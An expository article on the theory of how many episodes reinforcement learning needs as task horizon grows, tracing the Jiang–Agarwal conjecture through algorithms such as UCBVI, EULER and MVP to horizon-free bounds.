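# How the sample complexity of reinforcement learning scales with task horizon

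## What is counted when we ask whether longer tasks are harder to learn?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. It attempts the task many times and collects rewards, which are numbers that reflect how well it is doing. Trials can wear down a robot, put a patient at risk, or use computing time in a simulator, so theorists ask how many trials an agent needs before it performs well, and which features of a task increase that number.

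A game of noughts and crosses ends within nine moves, while a program that repairs a large piece of software may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether the repair works. Longer tasks look harder to learn because there are more chances to go wrong and an early mistake may only show much later. Whether they provably need more trials is a separate question. Published answers range from "no more" to "exponentially more", and they can all be right because they rest on different choices about what counts as a trial, a reward and a step.

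### A maze with five rooms

In a simple example, an agent moves through five rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in room 1, and the exit is in room 5. At every step the agent chooses left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches room 5, and no other reward. The attempt ends after five steps, whether or not the agent got out.

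Each room is a *state*, and left and right are the *actions*. Theorists write S for the number of states and A for the number of actions, so here S = 5 and A = 2. The *transitions* are the probabilities of landing in each room, given the agent's current room and action. One complete attempt is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, H, which is also 5 here. This setup is a Markov decision process, meaning the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

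A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the average total reward it collects in an episode. The policy "always go right" gets out if at least four of its five moves succeed. Its value is about 0.92, the highest of any policy. Tossing a coin at every step has a value of about 0.08. At the start, the agent doesn't know where the exit is or that a move succeeds with probability 0.9. It can only walk around and count what happens after each combination of room and action. The problem is *tabular* because there are only ten combinations, few enough to learn each one separately.

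An agent can't be certain that it has found the best policy after a finite number of attempts, so theorists settle for one that is nearly best. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the best value. In the maze, with ε = 0.1, any policy worth at least 0.82 is ε-optimal. *Sample complexity* is the number of episodes an algorithm needs to return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) call the task of finding such a policy best-policy identification. They distinguish this meaning of sample complexity from another, the number of episodes in which the algorithm plays a policy whose value is more than ε below the best.

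*Regret* measures how much reward an agent loses while it learns. It is the gap between the best value and the value of the policy in use, added up over all the episodes played. An agent that chooses by coin toss for 20 episodes in the maze and then always goes right has a regret of about 17, because it loses 0.84 on average in each of those 20 episodes.

Low regret also leads to a good policy. If the regret after K episodes is at most √(SAK), the average gap per episode is at most √(SA/K). An agent that picks one of its K past policies at random can expect that average gap, which is at most ε once K reaches SA/ε². *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reverse does not hold. A learner can explore in every episode, do badly in all of them, and still end up with an excellent policy. Which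 measure matters depends on the use. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the example of a treatment policy learned from hospital records, where someone must certify the final policy before it is used on patients.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

An *upper bound* on sample complexity means that a particular algorithm needs at most a given number of episodes on every problem in some class. A *lower bound* means that every algorithm needs at least a given number of episodes on some problem in the class, though that problem may differ between algorithms. To prove a lower bound, theorists usually build a family of problems that look almost identical but have different best policies, and work out how much data it takes to tell them apart.

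When the upper and lower bounds match, they determine the *minimax* sample complexity, which is the smallest worst-case number of samples that any algorithm can achieve across the problems considered. Theorists normally ignore constants and logarithmic factors when they compare bounds, but the logarithms matter when the claim is that a bound does not depend on H at all.

A minimax figure describes the hardest problem in a class. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) remark in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees. The figure also depends on the class, since enlarging the class can make the worst case harder but never easier. An upper bound for a large class therefore covers every smaller class within it, while a lower bound for the large class may fail for a smaller one. Two theorems with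 different powers of H need not contradict each other, because they may cover different classes, and it is worth checking this before comparing the exponents.

The baseline for long tasks is the *contextual bandit*, a task with a single decision. In the maze, the agent would land in a random room, take one action, collect the reward and stop. Estimating an average reward to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, and there are SA averages to estimate, so the sample complexity is of order SA/ε². In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) frame the debate as whether a task with many steps requires more episodes than a task with one.

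### Putting rewards on a common scale

That comparison is fair only if ε means the same thing in both tasks. In much of the literature, the reward at each step can be as high as 1, so the total reward for an episode can be as high as H. An error of ε = 1 is then a tenth of the maximum when H = 10 and a thousandth of it when H = 1,000. Holding ε fixed as H grows therefore requires greater relative accuracy on longer tasks, and this accounts for part of the increase in the number of samples needed.

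The remedy is to divide every reward by H. The problem stays the same, but the total reward now lies between 0 and 1, and an error of ε becomes η = ε/H, the error as a fraction of the maximum. Because the bounds grow as one over the square of the error, this rescaling accounts for a factor of H². For example, the lower bound SAH²/ε², which holds for problems like the maze when the reward at each step can be as high as 1, becomes SA/η², which does not depend on H. With ten state-action pairs, H = 100 and ε = 1, both formulas give 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants. If H rises to 1,000 and ε stays at 1, the count rises to 10 million, but the learner must now come within 0.1% of the maximum instead of 1%. If the target stays at 1%, the count stays at 100,000.

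Dividing by H limits the reward at each step to 1/H, but many tasks give more than that in a single step. The maze gives a reward of 1 in one step, five times the limit. To fit within the limit, the reward at the exit would have to be 0.2. The best policy would then be worth about 0.18, so an error of 0.1 would be more than half of the achievable reward. Matching the old accuracy requires ε = 0.02, which multiplies the number of episodes by 25, or H².

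For this reason, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) proposed a weaker condition in *Open Problem*. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to at most 1 in every possible episode, however they are spread across the steps. This *bounded total reward* convention allows everything the 1/H cap allows, plus "spiky" rewards, including the extreme case of an outcome reward, a single score at the end. The weaker condition makes learning harder because the learner must handle a larger class of problems.

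The factor of H² has now appeared twice, with different meanings. It is only a change of units when we go from rewards of up to 1 per step to rewards of up to 1/H per step. When we go from the 1/H cap to bounded total reward, the factor comes from a crude method, which shrinks the rewards until an old theorem applies. Zhang, Ji and Du say this method adds a factor of H for regret and H² for sample complexity, and they note that it is wasteful. An algorithm designed for spiky rewards may avoid these extra factors.

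### When the rules change from step to step

The floor of the maze is equally slippery at every step, so the transitions are the same throughout the episode and the problem is *time-homogeneous*. If a caretaker mopped the floor on a schedule, so that it was wet at step 2 and dry at step 4, the problem would be *time-inhomogeneous*. What the agent learned about room 3 at step 2 would no longer help it in room 3 at step 4, and it would have to learn about 50 combinations of room, action and step instead of ten combinations of room and action. In general, the number of unknowns in a time-inhomogeneous problem grows in proportion to H.

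Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove lower bounds for both kinds of problem, with rewards of up to 1 per step. The table lists these bounds and the same bounds divided by H, all without logarithmic factors.

| Transitions | Up to 1 per step, error ε | At most 1 per episode, error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | SAH²/ε² | SA/ε² |
| May differ between steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH/ε² |

On the common scale, the bound for time-homogeneous problems equals the bound for contextual bandits. The bound for time-inhomogeneous problems still has one factor of H, which changing the units cannot remove.

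Even in a time-homogeneous environment, the best policy may depend on the time step. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) give a small example in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns 1/H for each step it stays in a room and 1 for leaving, after which it earns nothing. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then leave, for a total of 2 − 1/H. An agent that always stays, or leaves at once, earns 1. The learner therefore has to compare policies that can act differently at each of the H steps.

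### Decisions, tokens and hours

A step is easy to identify in the maze, but for an agent built on a language model we can choose what counts as one. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the agent acts in turns, writing a search query or command and getting an answer from the environment. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 2,048 episodes of a search agent that contained 16,323 turns, or about eight per episode. If a turn averaged 200 tokens, an eight-turn episode would have a horizon of 8 in turns and 1,600 in tokens. The researchers prove that both descriptions give every episode the same probability and final reward, so the task is the same in either case.

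*SeeUPO* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single-response task becomes a contextual bandit because the whole response counts as one action. This redefinition reduces a horizon of several hundred to 1, but it moves the difficulty into the number of actions, A, which appears in every bound above. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token response is one choice among 10^1000.

There is still a good argument for counting turns. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model, divides episodes into "interaction chunks" on the grounds that the vast majority of tokens have no external effect. Each chunk is a stretch of text that leads to one change in the environment. A horizon measured in chunks or turns counts the points at which the environment can respond, which is close to what H means in the maze.

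*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length differently, by the time a human expert needs to complete it. On this page METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task can be before an agent's predicted chance of success drops to one half. METR treats the human time as a measure of difficulty and warns against reading it as the time the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The measure also doesn't add up as H does. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row would multiply H by a thousand, but METR would call them a one-hour task done a thousand times. An "eight-hour task" in this sense doesn't correspond to a fixed number of decisions.

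Finally, wall-clock time is how long an episode takes, including any wait for tools. Running an hour-long test suite adds one decision to the horizon but an hour to the episode. Wall-clock time does not appear in the theorems, but it limits how many episodes a lab can run in a week.

### Episodes and steps

Sample complexity is measured in episodes, and longer tasks have more steps per episode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues state their result for time-inhomogeneous problems as SAH³/ε² episodes, or equivalently SAH⁴/ε² individual transitions. Even in the best case, where the number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the horizon, the number of steps is proportional to H, and the computation required grows with it. If 1,000 episodes suffice at every horizon, the agent takes 10,000 steps when H = 10 and 10 million when H = 10,000.

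Li and colleagues count an episode as fully used even if the agent stops at step √H, so breaking off early does not reduce the count. They also consider a more generous setting, in which the learner may restart at any moment from any state. Even there, they note, every algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to H to find a near-optimal policy. They therefore count queries in batches of H, so that one batch contains as much data as one episode. Researchers thus agree that the number of steps must grow with H, but dispute whether the number of episodes must grow too.

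### The question as Jiang and Agarwal posed it

Jiang and Agarwal raised the dispute in a four-page note for the 2018 Conference on Learning Theory. Reinforcement learning researchers regard long horizons as very challenging, yet the best sample-complexity bounds of the time depended on the horizon only "at a superficial level". Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions behind those bounds had hidden the difficulty. One candidate was the 1/H cap on single rewards. Another was the requirement of very high accuracy, since the terms containing H became negligible only when ε was far below 1/H. They asked whether anyone could prove a lower bound that depends on the horizon without such assumptions.

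Li and colleagues ask how many episodes an agent needs to learn a policy whose value falls short of the best policy's by at most ε times the maximum possible total reward. The transitions and rewards are unknown but the same at every step, and each episode starts from the same unknown distribution over states. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must grow polynomially with the horizon H, even when the number of states S and the number of actions A stay fixed.

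## Why was the number of episodes expected to grow with the horizon?

A short calculation makes the conjecture plausible, although later work refuted it. Zhang, Ji and Du give the conjectured minimum as SAH/ε² episodes, which is H times as many as a contextual bandit needs. With ten state-action pairs, H = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 episodes instead of 1,000. This assumes that the rewards in an episode sum to at most 1 and that the transitions are the same at every step.

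### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent must complete 100 actions in a row, each of which succeeds with probability 0.999, and earns a reward of 1 only if all of them succeed. The task's true value is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. If the agent estimates each action's probability of success as 0.998, it will predict a value of 0.998^100, or about 0.819. An error of only 0.001 at each step therefore produces an error of 0.086 in the predicted value, which is about 86 times as large.

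The *simulation lemma* turns this observation into an exact formula. It compares the value V of a policy in the real environment with the value V̂ that the agent computes from its own estimates. Let P stand for the true transition probabilities and P̂ for the estimated ones, and let PV₂ be the average value of the state at step 2 when the probabilities are P. If the agent knows the rewards, they cancel out, and the two values at step 1 differ by

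V̂₁ − V₁ = P̂V̂₂ − PV₂ = (P̂ − P)V̂₂ + P(V̂₂ − V₂).

The term (P̂ − P)V̂₂ is a new error, which arises because the agent weighs the possible next states with the wrong probabilities. The term P(V̂₂ − V₂) is the error already present at step 2, averaged over the states the policy actually reaches. The error at step 2 splits in the same way into a new error and the error at step 3, and so on until the episode ends. The total error is therefore a sum of H new errors, one per step. If none of them exceeds η, the agent's prediction is within Hη of the true value.

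The closely related *performance-difference lemma* compares two policies in one environment, rather than one policy in two environments. It also gives a sum over the H steps, where each term is the value lost at that step by taking one policy's action instead of the other's. Proofs of regret bounds usually start from such a sum. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) splits the error at each step into four parts: the rewards, the estimated transitions, the algorithm's deliberate optimism and a smaller remainder.

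To predict values to within ε, the agent needs η to be about ε/H. An average of n observations between 0 and 1 is typically off by about 1/√n, so the agent needs about H²/ε² observations of each state-action pair, or SAH²/ε² across all SA pairs. Each episode provides H observations, so the agent needs about SAH/ε² episodes, which is the conjectured rate. Doubling H doubles the observations per episode but quadruples the number the agent needs, so the number of episodes doubles.

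### Planning backwards from the last step

Most tabular algorithms use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the agent only compares immediate rewards. At the step before, it adds each immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow, and it repeats this until it reaches step 1. The estimates at each step therefore contain errors carried back from later steps as well as new ones.

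Exploration bonuses also accumulate over the horizon. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) analysed UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state-action pair. The bonus shrinks as the agent visits the pair more often, so the agent is drawn to pairs it knows little about. In the simpler version of UCBVI, the bonus after n visits is proportional to 1/√n and covers the largest plausible error. These bonuses add up over H steps, just as the errors do. On the common scale, the regret bound for this version after K episodes is of order √(SAHK). It therefore needs at most order SAH/ε² episodes, the number that Jiang and Agarwal conjectured every algorithm would need.

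Passing estimates backwards can even make regret grow exponentially with the horizon H. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and moves it towards the observed reward plus the current estimate for the next step. The early estimates for the next step are poor, and a plain average gives them as much weight as the later, better ones. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, replaced the plain average with a learning rate of (H + 1)/(H + t) at the t-th visit, which gives more weight to recent updates. They describe this choice as crucial for avoiding exponential regret. They also show that Q-learning can take on the order of A^(H/2) steps if it explores only by choosing an occasional random action. With two actions (A = 2) and H = 100, that is about 10^15 steps. This exponential growth comes from the algorithm, not the task, since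 Q-learning with a suitable bonus and learning rate avoids it.

The proofs also worked backward, bounding the error at step H, then at step H − 1, and so on, with a little more error added at each step. Zhang, Ji and Du identify this backward induction as the main technical barrier to removing polynomial dependence on the horizon.

### Why the errors add up more slowly than expected

The calculation that leads to SAH/ε² is too pessimistic in assuming that the value of the next state can vary over the whole range from 0 to 1 at every step. In the task with 100 actions, each action almost always succeeds, so there is little variation to average out. About 1,000 observations are enough to estimate a success probability of 0.999 with a typical error of 0.001. Estimating a probability of 0.5 with the same precision would take 250,000 observations, but a 100-step task whose steps each failed half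 the time would almost never succeed.

Azar and colleagues used this to prove a better bound. By the *law of total variance*, the variances of the next-state values over an episode add up to at most the variance of the episode's total reward. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1, so the average variance per step is at most 1/H. The typical error per step after n observations then falls from 1/√n to 1/√(Hn), and H such errors add up to √(H/n) instead of H/√n. The agent therefore needs only H/ε² observations of each state-action pair. Multiplying by SA and dividing by the H observations in an episode gives SA/ε² episodes, the same as for a contextual bandit.

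To use this, the refined version of UCBVI bases its bonus on the observed variance of the next-state values. A state-action pair whose outcomes hardly affect the rest of the episode gets a small bonus, even if the agent has visited it only a moderate number of times.

The regret of Zanette and Brunskill's EULER algorithm depends on how much the value of the next state varies in the task at hand. If the transitions and rewards are deterministic, this variance is zero, and the agent needs to see each transition only once. They also consider a standard hard exploration problem, a chain of N states with N steps per episode and the reward at the far end. Naive strategies can take exponentially long to solve it, but the variance at each step is at most about 1/N, so the main term in EULER's regret is smaller than the worst-case term by a factor of N. A long horizon therefore doesn't make a task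 hard to learn if little depends on chance at each step.

### What theorists could prove before 2020

The variance argument applies to the values of the best policy, but the agent has only estimates of them. It computes these from the same data as its transition probabilities, so the algorithm must add an allowance for errors in the value estimates. This allowance shrinks like 1/n, faster than the main error of 1/√n, but it still accumulates over the episode. It is a main source of the *burn-in term*, the part of a bound that becomes smaller relative to the rest as the target accuracy increases.

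Besides UCBVI, EULER and the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues, UBEV and ORLC were important algorithms in this period. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, designed UBEV to limit the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than ε, for every ε at once. *Policy Certificates* (2018) introduced ORLC, which gives a guarantee for each episode on how far its policy can be from the best, so that users can intervene if the guarantee is too weak.

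The table gives the number of episodes for each algorithm, without constants and logarithms. The ORLC figures come from Zhang, Ji and Du. The others come from the original regret bounds, and some of their burn-in terms differ from those Zhang, Ji and Du list.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Largest reward in one step | Leading term | Burn-in term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, refined version | Same at every step | 1/H | (SA + H)/ε² | S²AH/ε |
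| UBEV | May differ between steps | 1/H | SAH²/ε² | S³A²H/ε |
| Optimistic Q-learning | May differ between steps | 1/H | SAH²/ε² | (SA)^1.5 H^3.5/ε |
| ORLC | Same at every step | 1/H | SA/ε² | S²AH²/ε |
| EULER | Same at every step | 1 | SA/ε² | (S²AH² + S^1.5 AH^2.5)/ε |

The leading terms for UBEV and Q-learning contain H². One factor of H is unavoidable because their setting allows transitions to differ from step to step, so these algorithms are a factor of H worse than the best possible. The leading terms for ORLC and EULER do not contain H. For EULER, this holds even when the whole reward can arrive in a single step, the case Jiang and Agarwal asked about. The bound for UCBVI also has a separate H/ε² term, which is negligible only if the task has at least as many state-action pairs as steps.

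All five burn-in terms grow with the horizon. Jin and colleagues said it was unclear whether their term was essential or a product of their analysis, and Zanette and Brunskill left the same question open for EULER.

### High accuracy hides the horizon

UCBVI's burn-in term is smaller than SA/ε² only if the error ε is below 1/(SH). With five states, two actions and H = 1,000, that is 0.02% of the maximum reward. At a more realistic ε = 0.1, SA/ε² is 1,000 episodes, while the burn-in term is 500,000 and the separate H/ε² term adds another 100,000.

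An error below 1/H is a stricter target than a long task usually needs. If a robot earns 1/1,000 for each step it stays upright in a 1,000-step episode, then to come within 1/H of the best policy it can lose no more than one step's reward on average. Few engineers would care whether the robot falls at step 999 or step 1,000, but they would want to know how many attempts it takes to learn to stay upright for most of the episode. Zhang, Ji and Du likewise argue that the older bounds are informative only when the agent plays far more than H episodes, whereas the interesting question for long tasks is what it can learn from far fewer.

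Constants and logarithms make the burn-in term even larger. Azar and colleagues' bound matches the lower bound once the total number of steps exceeds H³S³A, provided that SA is at least H. For the five-room maze, this is 6,250 episodes of five steps each. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reworked the proof, added a constant factor they believe the original had missed, and cut the burn-in term to about a quarter. Even with their smaller constants and δ = 0.05, the leading term exceeds the burn-in term in the maze only after about 4.3 billion episodes. At that point, the bound still allows an average loss of about 1 per episode, which is more than the best policy earns.

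UCBVI performs much better than its guarantee. Drago and colleagues ran it on small random problems with three states, three actions and horizons of 5 and 10, for up to a million episodes. The version with variance-based bonuses had far lower regret than the version with simple bonuses. They also tested it on RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which a swimmer must move against a current, and their smaller bonus constants cut the regret roughly in half, although the order of the bound stayed the same. These experiments suggest that much of the burn-in term comes from loose analysis, but horizons of 5 and 10 are too short to show how the number of episodes actually needed grows with H.

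### Why the lower bounds did not settle the question

The lower bounds known at the time were consistent with the conjecture but didn't support it. In a typical construction, the agent starts in one of many states and picks an action, and one action leads to a good state slightly more often than the others. The agent then stays where it lands, earning 1 at every remaining step in the good state and nothing in the bad state. Only the first action affects the total reward, so the task is a contextual bandit no matter how long the episode lasts.

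The wait multiplies the reward by about H, so a difference of only about ε/H between the actions' probabilities causes a loss of ε. Detecting a difference that small takes H²/ε² attempts, which is the source of the factor H² in the bound SAH²/ε². Zanette and Brunskill point out that in Jiang and Agarwal's setting, the existing lower bounds lose this factor and with it all dependence on the horizon. A lower bound that grew with H there would need a different construction, in which the agent must learn about many steps at once and the errors accumulate.

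EULER's bound had already shown that the conjectured minimum of SAH/ε² episodes could not hold at every accuracy. For a problem with five states, two actions and H = 1,000, the bound falls below that minimum once ε is less than about 0.00001, again ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.1, however, the lower bound was 1,000 episodes and EULER's upper bound was about 7.6 billion, so neither ruled out the conjectured figure of one million.

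## How can the number of episodes stop depending on the horizon?

The variance argument brings the leading term down to SA/ε² because the variances of the steps add up to no more than a constant, however many steps there are. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy, and at each step we forecast its final score as the reward collected so far plus the value of the current state. The forecast changes only when the next state happens to be better or worse than average. These changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final score, which is at most 1/4 for a score between 0 and 1.

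In the task with 100 actions that each succeed with probability 0.999, every step contributes between 0.0008 and 0.0009. These contributions sum to 0.086, the variance of a score that equals 1 with probability 0.905 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 actions, the sum rises only to 0.23.

After n observations of each state-action pair, the errors therefore add up to at most about √(H/n), so each pair needs about H/ε² observations. Each episode provides H observations, which cancels this factor of H. Rarely visited pairs get fewer observations, but errors about them also matter less often.

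Zanette and Brunskill obtained this leading term with their EULER algorithm. They took it as a sign that long tasks with sparse rewards may not be much harder than short ones if the total reward is at most 1. But their burn-in term still grew with H.

Zhang, Ji and Du traced this growth to a term that earlier algorithms add to the exploration bonus to allow for errors in the estimated values. In the analysis, keeping the sum of these terms below ε requires the estimated values at every step to be within about ε/H of the true ones. Reaching that accuracy, which is about 0.0001 when ε = 0.1 and H = 1,000, takes a number of episodes at least proportional to H.

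### Testing a finite list of policies on recorded data

*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture with an algorithm that avoids backward planning. The algorithm lists a finite set of policies, estimates the value of each, and returns the one with the highest estimate.

The list is built by rounding every transition probability and every reward to a multiple of a small grid width, ε/(32SH). This leaves a finite number of possible problems, and the list contains one best policy for each. Rounding changes the value of any policy by at most 4SH grid widths, so the best policy for a suitable rounded problem loses at most ε/4 in the real one. This step uses the pessimistic calculation in which errors grow in proportion to H, but here that growth only requires a finer grid.

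A problem with five states and two actions has 60 numbers to round. With ε = 0.1, the list has at most about 10^372 policies when H = 1,000 and at most about 10^552 when H = 1,000,000. The number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of the list's length, because the chance of badly misjudging any one policy falls exponentially as the amount of data grows. Making the horizon a thousand times longer increases this logarithm by about half. If the list instead contained every policy that may act differently at each step, its length would grow from 10^1505 to about 10^1,500,000, and the logarithm would grow a thousandfold.

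The agent can't try 10^372 policies, so Wang and colleagues reuse data. For each state-action pair, the algorithm keeps a list of the outcomes it has seen, in order. To simulate a new policy, it starts in the first state, looks up the action the policy would take there, and moves to the first recorded outcome for that pair. It crosses this outcome off and continues from the new state. In the maze, if the list for "room 3, right" begins with room 4, room 4, room 3, a simulated agent stays in room 3 the third time it goes right from there. Since the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the algorithm can use an outcome recorded at step 2 to simulate step 900. A completed simulation has the same distribution as a real episode.

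A simulation fails if a list runs out, so the algorithm runs many copies of the procedure, each with its own recorded data, and counts the failures. If at most a fraction 3ε/16 of the copies fail, it scores the failed copies as zero, which causes only a small error. If more fail, the agent runs the policy in the real environment and adds the results to the lists.

The agent rarely has to carry out a new policy. If failures are frequent, the new policy visits some state-action pair at least twice as often as any policy the agent has already carried out. A policy can visit a pair at most H times per episode, so the maximum for each pair can double only about log₂H times. With ten pairs and H = 1,000, the agent carries out at most about 100 of the 10^372 policies.

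The exact bound, up to a constant, is

(S³A³ log²H / ε³) · log(SA/ε) · [S²A log(HS/ε) + log(1/δ)]

episodes, or roughly S⁵A⁴ log³H/ε³. One factor of log H comes from the length of the list. The other two come from the number of policies the agent carries out, since each new one makes the algorithm collect fresh data for all the earlier ones, to keep the samples independent.

This settled the conjecture, because a power of log H eventually falls below any fixed power of H. The method is impractical because a computer would have to work through the entire list. Its dependence on S, A and ε is also worse than in earlier bounds. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the true number of episodes needed is only SA/ε² times a power of log H. They left open whether an algorithm with a reasonable running time could achieve a logarithmic dependence on H.

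### Optimistic planning without the extra allowance

Zhang, Ji and Du answered that question with Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP). Like UCBVI, MVP estimates the transition probabilities, plans backwards from the last step and adds a bonus to each state-action pair. After n visits to a pair, the bonus is

c₁√(Var · ι/n) + c₂√(r̂ · ι/n) + c₃ · ι/n.

Here Var is the estimated variance of the next state's value, r̂ is the estimated reward, and ι = ln(2/δ). The constants are about 51, 2.8 and 60. Unlike the bonuses in earlier algorithms, this one has no term for the gap between the estimated and true values of the next state.

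The bonus must still keep every estimate at or above the true best value, because an agent that underestimates a good action may never try it again. Suppose the estimates for step h + 1 are high enough. If the agent used the true values at step h + 1, ordinary statistics would guarantee a high enough estimate at step h. The agent instead uses its estimates for step h + 1, which are at least as large, so its estimate at step h should also be high enough. This holds only if raising the next-step values never lowers the estimate.

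A bonus based on variance can make the estimated value of a state-action pair fall when one of its next states becomes more valuable. Suppose 24 of 25 visits to the pair led to a state worth 0.5 and one led to a state worth 0. The average is 0.48, and a bonus of two standard errors adds 0.039, for an estimate of 0.519. If the value of the bad state rises to 0.5, the average rises to 0.5, but the variance and the bonus drop to zero, so the estimate falls to 0.5.

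The term proportional to 1/n fixes this problem, which arises only when the variance term is smaller than a suitable multiple of 1/n. A bonus equal to the larger of the variance term and that multiple would stay constant in those cases. MVP's actual bonus is at least as large as a bonus of this form, so the argument holds at every step, from the last to the first.

Zhang, Ji and Du also had to show that the variances of the estimated values add up to a small total, since the running-forecast argument doesn't apply to estimates. They avoided working backwards step by step. In simplified form, their inequality is

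total variance of V ≤ noise in V² + 2 · (value lost through poor actions) + 2 · (total reward).

The last term is at most 2 because the total reward is bounded. The second term is roughly the regret, which the algorithm keeps small. The noise in V² is about the square root of the total variance of V². The same inequality applies to that variance, with V⁴ on the right-hand side, and the argument repeats for higher powers. All these powers lie between 0 and 1, so each total variance is at most H. Taking repeated square roots reduces this crude limit quickly. For H = 1,000, it falls to 32, then 5.6, then 2.4. About log₂H repetitions are enough, and they add logarithms of H to the bound.

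MVP's regret after K episodes is of order √(SAK) + S²A, and it needs

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, both up to powers of logarithms that include log H. The leading term matches the contextual bandit as soon as ε is below about 1/S, and this threshold doesn't depend on H. For five states, two actions, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1,500 episodes, or about 10,000 with one factor of log H. Jiang and Agarwal's conjectured minimum for this problem was one million.

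MVP's constants are large. The number of episodes grows with the square of the bonus, so c₁ alone could multiply the leading term by about 2,600, and the full guarantee may exceed one million episodes at H = 1,000. But the constants stay the same as H grows, while the conjectured minimum increases in proportion to H.

### Comparing whole episodes instead of single steps

A *horizon-free bound* on the number of episodes doesn't depend on H, even logarithmically. After 2020, it was unclear whether one existed. Li and colleagues observed that the logarithms seemed impossible to remove from the existing proofs. Wang and colleagues needed a grid at least as fine as ε/H and a count that could double until it reached H, and MVP's recursion started from a total variance of H.

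Li and colleagues proved the first horizon-free bound by comparing the probabilities of entire episodes in the real and the estimated environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with probability 1/2 each, and the agent takes it 10,000 times in an episode. From 10,000 observations, it might estimate the probabilities as 0.505 and 0.495. If the episode has 5,000 transitions to each state, the first error alone makes its estimated probability too large by a factor of about 10^21. The second error almost cancels the first, because the two estimates must sum to 1. The estimated model therefore assigns the episode (1.01 × 0.99)^5,000, or about 61%, of its true probability. With a constant factor more data, the ratio of estimated to true probability comes as close to 1 as required.

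The cancellation works for episodes in which the outcomes occur in roughly their expected proportions. The proof leaves out the remaining episodes because their total probability is small. It also leaves out episodes containing transitions so rare that the agent is unlikely to see them. For all other episodes, H observations per state-action pair are enough for an accurate model, up to factors that depend only on S, A and ε. If the learner can restart from any state, this gives a bound of S⁶A⁴ log(1/δ)/ε³ batches of H queries.

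An agent that learns by playing episodes must also reach the states it needs to learn about. If it tried every policy that can act differently at each step, the number of attempts would grow exponentially with H. Li and colleagues instead use *stationary* policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. With ten states and five actions, there are 5^10 of these, or about 10 million, regardless of the horizon.

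Li and colleagues show that stationary policies explore well enough, although the guarantee involves an enormous factor. If some policy visits a state-action pair f times on average, then some stationary policy visits it at least f/S^O(S) times, where S is the number of states. The proof uses the fact that a path longer than S steps must return to a state it has already visited. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter path that is at least as probable. They then count paths to show that, under a stationary policy, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the expected number of visits to a state by at most 4S^(4S), which is 4 × 10^40 for ten states.

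The algorithm tries pairs of stationary policies, using the first to reach a state and the second to collect data there. It needs

(SA)^O(S) · log(1/δ)/ε⁵

episodes. The same data are enough to estimate the value of every policy to within ε, including policies that depend on the step, so the agent has in effect learned the whole environment. If S and A are fixed, the number of episodes stays constant however long the task becomes. The constant is astronomical even for ten states.

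### A large enough first sample

Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, replaced the exponential dependence on S with a polynomial one. They started from MVP and looked for where log H entered. One place was the recursion through higher powers, which they replaced with a direct bound on the variance of a product of two random variables. This change also simplifies the original proof for MVP.

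The second source was harder to remove. Proofs of this kind sum 1/n over all visits to a state-action pair, where n is the number of earlier visits. Over K episodes of H steps, this sum can reach about log(KH). If H is as large as 2^K, log(KH) exceeds K, and the regret bound is no better than the loss from failing in every episode.

Most of that sum comes from early visits, which an agent can collect quickly. If a pair comes up 500,000 times in each million-step episode, the sum over 1,000 episodes is about 20 when counted from the first visit. If the count starts after the first episode, when the agent already has 500,000 observations, the sum is about ln(1,000), or 7. The second figure stays the same for billion-step episodes because the starting count also grows with H. An agent therefore avoids the log H if it begins with a sample comparable to what one good episode could provide.

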